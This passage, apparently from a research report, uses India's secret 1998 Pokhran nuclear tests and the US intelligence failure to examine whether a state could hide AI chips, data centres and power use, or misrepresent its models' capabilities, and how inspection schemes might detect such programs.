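The engineers lowered the first three devices into their shafts overnight and sealed the last shaft at 7:30 a.m. on 11 May, 90 minutes before the planned firing time. Strong winds delayed the test until about 3:45 p.m., when India fired all three devices at once. It announced the tests the same day. On 13 May it fired two smaller devices. Two weeks later, in *Recent Nuclear Tests in Pokhran* (1998), Vajpayee told parliament that these had completed the series.

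India claimed the following yields, in kilotons. One kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT.

| Date | Device | Claimed yield |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb | 43 |
| 11 May | Fission bomb | 12 |
| 11 May | Small fission device | 0.2–0.3 |
| 13 May | Experimental device | 0.5 |
| 13 May | Experimental device | 0.3 |

Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The blasts on 11 May reached foreign seismic stations as a single shock, so nobody abroad could measure the devices separately. Some Western scientists put the total at 10 to 15 kilotons, far below India's figure of about 55. Foreign instruments did not detect the 13 May tests, which the world knew of only because India announced them.

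Wind delayed the test, which gave the US a last chance to see it coming. India had planned to detonate the devices at Pokhran at 9 a.m., which was 11:30 p.m. on Sunday, 10 May, in Washington. The Independent reported that "clear-cut" evidence of the preparations reached Washington at about midnight, after the planned time. The delay gave analysts about six more hours, but the people responsible were not on alert. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, one image analyst noticed suspicious activity and was still waiting for somebody to review his finding when India announced the test.

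Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, describes that Monday morning in *The Lost Half Century* (Brookings, 2004), the opening chapter of his memoir. The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau heard about the test from her deputy, who had heard about it from CNN. Talbott telephoned the deputy director of central intelligence for details, but the deputy director had not yet heard about the test.

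### The Jeremiah review

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, immediately asked Jeremiah, a retired vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report stayed secret, but he summarised it for journalists on 2 June, and the CIA (1998) published a transcript.

Jeremiah's main criticism was that American officials had assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave". They were used to politicians who made bold election promises and dropped some of them after considering the consequences. Testing would bring economic sanctions, so they did not expect India to do it. Jeremiah thought the BJP had been "dead serious". It had lost office after 13 days in 1996, so it wanted to act quickly. The CIA had assessed the new government on 13 April, four days after Vajpayee asked his scientists how soon they could test. Richelson, who obtained the paper,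 writes that it hardly discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent.

The US also had few people working on the problem, and Jeremiah said that one analyst was regularly assigned to it. Satellites collected far more pictures than analysts could examine, so much of the material went unused. Intelligence agencies gave priority to hostile states and to places where American troops were deployed. They also did not coordinate well enough to use a clue from one source to direct collection from another.

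American spies did not uncover the preparations either. Jeremiah called US human intelligence in general "seriously limited". Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998) relays a New York Times report that the CIA had not recruited anybody with information about India's nuclear intentions. India had recently expelled the agency's deputy station chief in Delhi for trying to recruit the head of Indian counterintelligence. India had also developed its nuclear program largely by itself, which Jeremiah said made some of its features harder to observe.

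Jeremiah recommended that the agencies consult outside experts to challenge their assumptions. This was sensible, but it might not have helped in 1998. Best quotes an American scholar of India who wrote in Foreign Affairs that spring that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the US by going openly nuclear. Jeremiah also consulted several other governments, and they had not expected the test either.

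### Indian skill or American inattention?

A journalist asked Jeremiah how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much was an Indian success. He answered, "About equal." Richelson told AFP something similar in 2006.

The best evidence of India's skill is that the same satellites detected its preparations in 1995 but gave no useful warning in 1998. Jeremiah credited India with "an effective denial activity". The Week's *POKHRAN2@20* (1998) points out that sandstorms are common in the desert where India tested, which also helped hide the work.

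Analysts later found signs in the existing material that something might have been going on, although a US official had said in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998), the day after the first tests, that the satellites "saw and heard nothing". Jeremiah had ten analysts study the material for about five days, but they already knew where and when the test had taken place. He added that similar activity had gone on at Pokhran for most of the decade, so an analyst in early May would have had to notice that the latest activity was unusual. Burr still concludes that the pictures could have given early warning if analysts had studied them in time.

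The record of 1974 also suggests that American agencies were inattentive. They missed that test too, and the lessons India learned in 1995 cannot explain the earlier failure. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* quotes their review, which found that each agency had assumed the "other guy" was mainly responsible for finding evidence of India's intentions. Richelson calls the reviews of 1974 and 1998 "strikingly similar". The 1974 review had already recommended that the agencies give nuclear proliferation a higher priority and make sure that somebody examined the pictures analysts had asked for.

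The American analysts had reasonable grounds for their mistake, however. Carnegie Endowment's *India's Nuclear Bomb* (2001), an introduction to George Perkovich's history of the program, says that India had shown more restraint over decades than any other country with similar capacities, and that the tests shocked many Indians too. India had also come close to testing several times and stopped, so preparations at Pokhran had been a poor guide to whether a test would follow. In 1996, American weapons scientists at the Livermore laboratory had argued that Indian scientists knew their capability was inadequate and did not want to risk a failed test.

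The lack of close American attention probably mattered more than India's skill. India hid its preparations carefully, but only from a very small staff who checked occasionally and did not expect a test. Nobody knows whether the concealment would have survived a watch as close as the one the US kept in December 1995. The false belief that helped India most was that its new government would put economics first. The Americans already believed this, so Indian diplomats only had to avoid giving them reason to doubt it, which is consistent with Magruder's principle.

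It is also unclear how much India gained from the surprise. Jeremiah thought that a warning in 1998 would not have changed Vajpayee's mind. If he was right, secrecy spared India only a few weeks of telephone calls and threats, since the sanctions came anyway. But Vajpayee led a coalition of more than a dozen parties that had won its vote of confidence by only 275 to 260. Without secrecy, public American pressure might have frightened some of his partners, and he had already abandoned one test because his government was weak.

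### Hiding an event and hiding a program

India hid the timing of its tests. The Americans already knew about its nuclear program and were watching the test site at Pokhran. The CIA had assessed Indian nuclear work as early as 1958, and by 1988 it was reporting on India's plutonium, its test preparations and the aircraft that could carry a bomb. The BJP had even published its intention to go nuclear. An analyst could see digging at Pokhran as a continuation of earlier work, whereas new shafts at an unknown site would have needed an explanation.

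ThePrint's *Pokhran anniversary* (2018) traces the weapons program behind the 1998 tests back to March 1989 and says that it involved hundreds of secret steps, any one of which could have compromised the whole program if somebody had betrayed it. India did keep many details secret for years, but the program survived when the Americans exposed an important step in 1995. Foreign governments already suspected that India could build a bomb, so another leak would mostly have confirmed it.

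How long a secret must be kept matters as much as its subject. India had to keep its secret for 52 days, from Vajpayee's first order to the test. In a program that lasts years, the risk of a leak adds up. The risk in any one month would probably be higher too, because the program has to recruit staff, buy equipment and pay for it all.

India also knew it had to hide its preparations only until it tested. Its scientists could not fully prove their designs without an underground explosion, which anybody with a seismograph could detect. By then India would want other states to know about the test, so that they would recognise it as a nuclear power.

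An AI developer can test its model without any such explosion. It can run the tests on its own computers, in the same buildings where it trained the model, and satellite photographs of the data centres would not show the results. The nearest equivalent to a nuclear test is a public release, because it lets outsiders examine the model. But the developer decides whether to release a model, and a state that mainly wanted AI to speed up its own research might never release one.

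Using a model against a rival would also reveal something about the model's abilities. If a state carried out a cyberattack that seemed to need an exceptionally strong model, the victim would see the damage but might not know whether a model or a large team of skilled people had caused it. Seismologists faced a milder version of this problem after India's test on 11 May 1998. They had a date, a place and a physical measurement, but disagreed about how powerful the explosion was.

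## Could a state hide the computing power behind a large AI program?

A developer can test an AI model in private, but training a large one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which somebody has to make, sell, house, power, and cool. Each step leaves traces that different people can observe. A chip maker knows its customers, a utility knows how much electricity a site uses, and anybody can buy a satellite photograph of the roof. A rival state has to piece these partial views together, and some are much more reliable than others.

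### Chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a proposed AI agreement, Nvidia in the US and Huawei in China design them, and the companies that can manufacture them include TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China. The American government can therefore learn a lot about the world's chips by asking Nvidia who bought them. It cannot ask Huawei, so it has to estimate China's production from indirect evidence.

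The US restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers have met some of the demand since then. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimated that smuggled chips totalled 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. It was 90% confident that the true figure lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with indictments and press reports about chips that had left legal supply chains, which added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then allowed for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and assumed that investigators had caught about a quarter of the trade, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second used information about dealers in China, where reselling the chips is legal, so dealers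 look for customers openly and reporters can talk to them. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each seemed to handle and added some for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave about 700,000. The published estimate combines the two.

The export figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators catch. Nobody knows this share for chips, so Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which suggested 25% and 33%. If investigators caught 80% of smuggled chips, the 300,000 alleged chips would imply a total of 375,000. If they caught only 10%, the total would be 3 million, before any correction for false reports. Epoch AI considers both 10% and 80% possible.

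Two unproven cases also make up almost 90% of the alleged chips. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, but explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China in the indictment. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China.

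Other researchers have reached broadly similar figures. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 by extending a figure for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI also based much of its count of dealers on the think tank's work. Because the three estimates share a source, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

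Even so, an intelligence service could tolerate this much uncertainty if it only wanted to know China's total computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Adding the smuggled chips gives between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. The total is therefore uncertain by less than a factor of two, even though the number of smuggled chips is uncertain by more than a factor of five. The legal and domestic figure is itself an estimate, however.

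C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, used government documents and trade data rather than allegations. According to Chinese government documents, universities and research institutes in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. Trade data also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS writes that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, which fits with the small total: the two sets of records cover about $15 million of chips, or 0.6% of the amount in the Supermicro indictment. Such records can prove that restricted chips reach particular Chinese institutions, but they are little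 help in estimating how many do.

Smuggling chips is also different from hiding a program. Smugglers hide their shipments from American officials and then sell to whoever pays, so the chips may end up with hundreds of separate buyers. A government that wanted a covert project would have to gather many of them in a few places, and Epoch AI's estimate doesn't show whether China has done so. The estimate also leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers rent over the internet, which American rules generally permit. Even a complete count of the chips in China would miss some of the computing power that Chinese developers use.

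### Buildings

A large data centre takes a year or more to build, and anyone can follow the construction in satellite images. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an imagery analyst compares company announcements with images of two sites. One is in Ajman, United Arab Emirates (UAE), where the company Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each.

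Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. This was accurate, since a free European satellite image from the day before shows the outline of the site and fresh digging. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and parts of the foundation at the eastern end were still bare in August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company also pushed back its timetable. It first promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025, and later said that the first phase would end in December 2026.

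Khazna was probably advertising and had no obvious reason to deceive a foreign government. But the photographs would have exposed a state that made the same claim to exaggerate its compute. They are good evidence of construction because builders have to work in a fixed order, from clearing the ground through foundations, steel and roofing to installing power and cooling. Pictures taken before the roof goes on can even show how the builders plan to arrange the rows of computers.

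But the analyst already knew where to look. In May 2024, months before the announcement, the Ajman site showed only fenced yards and some storage units, which would have meant little to anyone who didn't know the plan. The Federation of American Scientists warns that satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look ordinary. A data centre and a warehouse can have the same large pale roof, so analysts look for substations and cooling equipment nearby. Smaller data centres may occupy existing offices or industrial buildings and show neither. Clouds can also hide a site for weeks.

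China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, according to a report described by George Washington University's national security media site, so an analyst would have to pick out a secret site among hundreds of ordinary ones. Satellite photographs can identify a data centre much more reliably than they can show who is using it. Giving a visible building a false purpose, as the Soviet Union did with the laboratories of Biopreparat, is therefore more useful to a state than hiding the building entirely.

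Analysts may also need to watch more buildings. In *Import AI 398*, his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2025) describes work by Google DeepMind, an AI developer, that made training a model across separate data centres 100 times more efficient in its use of network bandwidth. If such methods work at the largest scale, a rival could no longer assume that the biggest training runs happen in the biggest buildings. It would have to add up the compute at many sites and find out which of them were working together.

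### Power, cooling and heat

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre has to remove. Analysts can therefore estimate a site's power use from its electrical supply equipment or its cooling equipment. Colossus, the second site in the study by the Federation of American Scientists, illustrates both methods. It is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the American company xAI runs 200,000 AI chips.

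Photographs of xAI's Colossus show three electrical substations. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite picture that gave the capacity of two of them as 8 MW and 150 MW. The third is about the same size as the larger one, so an analyst could infer that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility later confirmed that xAI had asked for a second 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. The inference was good, but it relied on a number that the utility had chosen to publish. In a country where the state owns the grid and keeps its plans secret, a foreign analyst would have to guess one substation's capacity before inferring anything about the others.

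Memphis also shows that officials can miss equipment on their own territory, even when it is visible from the air, if nobody checks. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at the site, but aerial photographs commissioned by a group opposed to the turbines showed 35 in spring 2025. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite photograph from October 2025 shows 12.

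To estimate power from cooling, Epoch AI counts the cooling units on and around a building, measures their fans, and uses a mathematical model to convert the units' type, number and size into cooling capacity. The estimate for Colossus was between 200 and 500 MW, a range that includes the published figure of 300 MW. According to Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate, depending on how fast the operator runs the fans, which a photograph does not show.

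Epoch AI also acknowledges that it misses sites. It looks for data centres in news reports, rumours, existing databases and photographs, and it can overlook a site that appears in none of these. It is more likely to miss data centres under 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of compute. In November 2025 its map covered about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, partly because the project was new and had concentrated on the US. The low coverage therefore doesn't mean the other 85% was deliberately hidden. But the map also draws on building permits and other local documents, which researchers will find fewer of in a secretive country.

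Even a perfect measurement of a site's power would not identify its users. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from larger companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a particular data centre is sometimes secret. Commercial satellites can now take thermal pictures sharp enough to distinguish parts of a building, and the British company SatVu launched one in March 2026 with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Using them on data centres is so far only a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists. A thermal picture could show that the computers in a building were running, but it could not distinguish a bank's computers from a weapons laboratory's.

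### A worked example: half a million chips

A covert project with 500,000 H100 chips would draw about 650 MW if each chip needed 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. That assumption is reasonable and perhaps slightly low, since Colossus, with 200,000 chips and 300 MW, works out at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The project would draw nearly as much power as Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, which Epoch AI estimates at 691 MW. Prometheus has cost $18 billion so far, and an analyst can follow its construction in photographs.

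Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. If efficiency improved 1.6-fold every year, it would be about 6.6 times higher after four years, and the same amount of compute would need only 99 MW. That rate may be optimistic, so the table also shows a slower one.

| Years of improvement | Power for 500,000 H100-equivalents, at 1.6-fold a year | At 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 650 MW | 650 MW |
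| 1 | 406 MW | 500 MW |
| 2 | 254 MW | 385 MW |
| 3 | 159 MW | 296 MW |
| 4 | 99 MW | 228 MW |

At the faster rate, the project ends up at the size where Epoch AI says it becomes more likely to miss a data centre. At the slower rate, it remains more than twice that size. The project would not show up in national electricity statistics in either case, because China uses more than 1,000 gigawatts on average and 100 MW is less than a ten-thousandth of that. The people who run the local grid would be best placed to notice, but they usually answer to the government that is keeping the secret.

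However, installed chips do not become more efficient. To bring its power use down to 100 MW, the state would have to buy or make half a million H100-equivalents of the newest hardware, which export officials watch most closely. Older chips would be easier to collect over time but would need much more power. The state therefore cannot reduce its power use without exposing itself more in the chip trade.

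An analyst can make only a rough estimate of a site's computing power from a photograph. Suppose the cooling equipment suggests a site of 300 MW. If the chips are as efficient as H100s, the site holds about 230,000 of them. If they are four years newer and efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, it holds the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. The cooling estimate could also be off by a factor of two, so the full range is about 115,000 to 3 million H100-equivalents. Analysts can narrow it a great deal if they know which chips the owner bought, so a sales record and a photograph are far more useful together than either is alone.

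Whether half a million H100-equivalents is a large program depends on the date. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and roughly what xAI owned. A covert project with 500,000 would have had about three-quarters as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for the coming decade, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and the same project would have 0.25% of them. To keep up with open competitors, a state would have to keep expanding its secret project, and each expansion would require more deliveries, construction and power.

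### Suppliers and staff

A data centre also needs transformers, generators, network equipment and cooling plant, and the companies that sell them learn roughly how large a project is. Some of what foreigners know about China's plans comes from these suppliers. OODA Loop's *'Stargate of China' plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* describes a series of huge data centres on a 760-acre island in the Yangtze River, in the farming city of Wuhu, where an executive at one of the suppliers explained the project's ambition. A supplier usually knows how much equipment a customer ordered, but may know nothing about the models it will run. Suppliers may also exaggerate a project in the hope of selling more to it.

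The relationship can also work in the other direction. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the US could end up racing to build extremely powerful AI on hardware and software that the Chinese Communist Party had compromised. A country that buys components from its rival gives that rival an idea of what it is building, and perhaps a way to spy on the work.

Staff leave the weakest physical trace of a program. Satellite images of a data centre's car park show little more than that people work there. But engineers know what the chips are doing and can give the clearest account of it. Experts who stop publishing can also be a sign of a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. The same inference would be less reliable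 today, because AI companies keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, and a researcher who stops publishing has more often taken a well-paid job than joined a secret program.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's professional journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important to intelligence services. It predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap, but will also fill the world with disinformation and noise, and may weaken the security of electronic communications. A human source can reveal what a data centre is being used for, which photographs and trade records do not show. But the information is only as reliable as the source, and Germany was deceived when it trusted MI5's double agents.

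### Beijing Military City

Analysts who know that they could miss a hidden program may begin to see one in any large, secret site. China is building a very large military complex near its capital, and foreign commentators call the complex Beijing Military City. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, an online commentary, suggests that it could conceal a data centre for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The commentary argues that a state would need a huge, secure site for such a data centre, and that the complex fits this description.

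The main reason for doubt also comes from the commentary, whose writer found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in what the writer calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. The writer thinks the complex probably does serve as a protected command centre, but adds that a government with a covert program would try to hide the evidence.

That last point is true, but it does not make the suspicion stronger. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the complex contains a major AI data centre. If it is only a command centre, she has a 99% chance of seeing no sign of a data centre. If a hidden data centre would go unnoticed half the time, finding nothing should lower her estimate to 2.6%, because 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.9405) is about 0.026. If China could hide a data centre so well that she would see nothing 99% of the time, her estimate should stay at 5%. Finding nothing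 should raise it only if she would be less likely to see signs of a data centre when one is there than when it is not.

The site is also a poor test of what satellites can detect. Heavy construction, strong power supplies and guards would be suspicious at a supposed warehouse, but analysts should expect them at a military command centre. Better evidence of hidden computing power would be deliveries of AI chips, far more cooling equipment than a headquarters needs, or the arrival of people who train models. Nobody has publicly reported any of these at Beijing Military City.

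### How much could a state hide from inspectors?

All the estimates so far are for rivals that watch each other from outside. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed forecasts, has asked how much a state could hide if its rivals were allowed in. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and China slow AI development together and check each other's compliance. The group recommends this course but does not predict that it will happen.

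Astral Codex Ten explains that, in the scenario, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and investigators use the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to look for the rest. Finally, both countries move nearly all their chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. The project thinks that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In a podcast summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the world's AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare.

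In a comment under the follow-up post *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a reader quotes the main estimate from the project's supplement on covert projects. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the time the deal started (80% interval). The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not adjusted for the chance that the US later discovers them. In the scenario itself, the covert project has about 500,000.

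The estimate covers how much computing power China could divert without giving the US "unambiguous evidence of violation", which is a demanding standard. Governments often act on less, as the US did when it protested to India in 1995 over unclear satellite pictures. China might therefore divert 1% of the world's compute without leaving such evidence and still raise enough suspicion to endanger the agreement.

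The figure also assumes inspections that do not exist. The US and China have not agreed to control the chip supply together, no American auditor has the right to enter a Chinese data centre, and the monitoring equipment that the plan relies on would take one or two years to develop. The estimate also assumes that the US does its part competently. The 1.4% figure is therefore not a limit on what China could hide now. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips alone made up about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, with a range of about 1.3% to 7%. Those chips have many owners and do not form one secret project, but no inspector has a list of where they are.

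A covert project of this size would start far behind. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research and development. A project with 500,000 would have one two-hundredth as much compute for research as everyone else combined. The follow-up post estimates that having a tenth of the compute would make an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors) about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

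Extending that rule to a two-hundredfold gap is a large extrapolation, but it shows why the authors are fairly relaxed about covert projects. The central estimate would make progress about 62 times slower, so research that would take everybody else two months would take the covert project about ten years. At the ends of the interval it would take about three years or about twenty. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar conclusion, that a state with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The authors' interval does include three years, though, and a reader who thinks that is as likely as ten has reason to be much more concerned.

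The calculation also assumes that the covert project must make its own discoveries, but the plan requires companies to publish their research, so a secret project could use everything the open ones learned. The plan therefore lets compute grow while holding back improvements in method, because published methods, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. The follow-up post mentions a criticism by Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, that this piles up "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, each country could immediately switch an enormous stock of chips to unrestricted research without having had to hide anything.

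Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they remain substantially uncertain. They do not know whether governments could tell early on if thieves can steal a model's weights. They would also like a better estimate of the most a covert project could gain by distillation from stronger models. Both questions matter a great deal, because a state that stole a finished model would need only enough chips to run it. They say that most of their uncertainty about the effect of compute comes from not knowing how fast software is improving.

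Several groups are working on the missing inspections. Inspectors would have two jobs: checking that declared data centres do only what the rules allow, and checking that nobody has undeclared ones. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* addresses the first job. It outlines equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres to verify how the chips are used without exposing the owners' secrets. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on AI risk, is a working draft open to corrections from engineers and diplomats, so it is far from a system that either government could install. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

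Equipment inside declared buildings cannot find undeclared ones, so inspectors would still depend on chip records, photographs and informants. A deal would make all of these more useful. At present, a mysterious building with heavy cooling could belong to any of hundreds of ordinary owners. If each country had to list its data centres, any such building missing from the list would need an explanation. The AI Futures Project also hopes for better lie detectors, which would let inspectors question officials and engineers directly, but nobody yet has one reliable enough to support a treaty.

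Counting chips will also become less informative if developers learn to do more with fewer of them. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason the agreement could not last indefinitely. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, no government could be sure that its rival had not hidden that much computing power.

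## Could a state mislead its rivals about what its AI models can do?

Inspectors who counted every chip in a country would still not know how capable its AI models were. Two developers with the same compute can train models of very different ability, and an outsider cannot tell which is more capable without using them. A state that failed to hide its data centres might still hide or misrepresent what its models can do.

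### Why capability is harder to observe than compute

The weights of R1, the DeepSeek model that alarmed investors in January 2025, are about 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. A much better model could be the same size, and the data centre that trained it would look the same from above. The methods behind a model are even less visible, because an engineer can remember them.

Analysts therefore tend to track what they can observe. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. This works only if a state can tell how close its rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises the proposal for relying too much on chips, compute and data centres, when new algorithms,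 new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much. A developer whose methods need a third of the compute can match a competitor with three times as many chips, but an analyst who counted only chips would think the developer was far behind.

A nuclear test at least gives rivals a chance to correct a bad estimate. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949 without announcing it. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953, almost four years later. Weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the explosion, which corrected the mistake within weeks. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviets had a bomb until they saw more evidence, according to the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. The institute expects no equivalent of the filters for AI, and thinks people may take some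 time to agree that a superintelligent system exists.

Developers are sometimes unsure what their own models can do. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, and by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems. The pace surprised the company's mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. A foreign spy inside the company that August could not have reported an ability that nobody there yet knew about. Developers' tests can also understate what a model can do.

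### How outsiders judge a rival

Released models are the best evidence outsiders have, especially the Chinese ones whose weights anyone can download. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The measured lag between models depends partly on how the analyst defines catching up. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI compares models whose weights are public with the best models that companies keep closed. It counts an open model as having caught up if the statistical uncertainty leaves at least a 5% chance that it is better. On that rule, open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. With the same models and tests, the lag grows to six months if the open model's central score has to be higher.

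Percentages are even harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". The top American model led by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In late November, Ahmed reported that the best public American model scored 65 on another index, run by the company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28% lower. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. But much of the difference between the 2.7% and 28% gaps may come from the scales. On Epoch AI's index, the leading scores are above 150, and open models trail closed ones by about eight points, or roughly 5%. Epoch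 AI also describes those eight points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which sounds much larger. A government could make its country look close to the frontier or far behind it by choosing which true description to give.

Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Four American companies had overtaken it, though the model itself had not become worse.

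Counting a country's AI papers is a poor substitute for testing its models. China produced 17.8% of the world's AI research papers in 2024 and the US 7.6%, but in 2025 the US built 50 major models and China built 30. High test scores can also mislead if a developer achieved them by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese companies deny this. If the agencies are right, Chinese models' scores partly reflect American progress.

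All these measures cover only what developers have shown. The public lag, meaning the lag outsiders see, equals the real lag plus the time Chinese developers wait before releasing a model, minus the time American developers wait. Suppose the public lag is seven months. The delays below are illustrative.

| American delay before release | Chinese delay before release | Real Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
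| 1 month | 1 month | 7 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 12 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 2 months |
| 1 month | 8 months | None |

China could therefore be level with the US today only if its developers waited seven months longer than their American competitors to release their best models. One government laboratory could do that more easily than a group of companies that compete for customers. Most known long delays are American, which suggests that public scores are more likely to understate the American lead than to hide a Chinese one. However, American companies leak more, so outsiders are more likely to hear about their delays.

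### Models that stay inside the company

The internal–public gap is the difference between the best model a developer has and the best it has shown. *How useful is the information you get*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives two early examples. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, and later kept o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, secret for ten months. Redwood thought that competition had since made companies release models soon after testing them.

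Several American models in 2026 did not follow that pattern. In the spring Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected users. OpenAI repeatedly used unreleased models to solve mathematical problems and published the answers before releasing the models. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems in February. In May an unreleased model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and by the start of August an early version of GPT-6 Astra had produced the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of these ten problems but had not said how many others the model had failed to solve.

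OpenAI began training a model on 28 August, and on 8 September it released the model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. On 6 October it published hundreds more results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and said it was working to release the model responsibly. News reports in late November still described the model as unreleased. Outsiders therefore learned of one result within 11 days of the start of training, but almost three months after training began they still could not test the model.

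A rival could learn quite a lot from the October papers. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, or about nine groups for every 100 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a subscription service open to the public. The Indian Express adds that nearly every result came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, while the Navier–Stokes result had taken a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars. A rival could conclude that the model did not need an enormous budget to do original mathematics.

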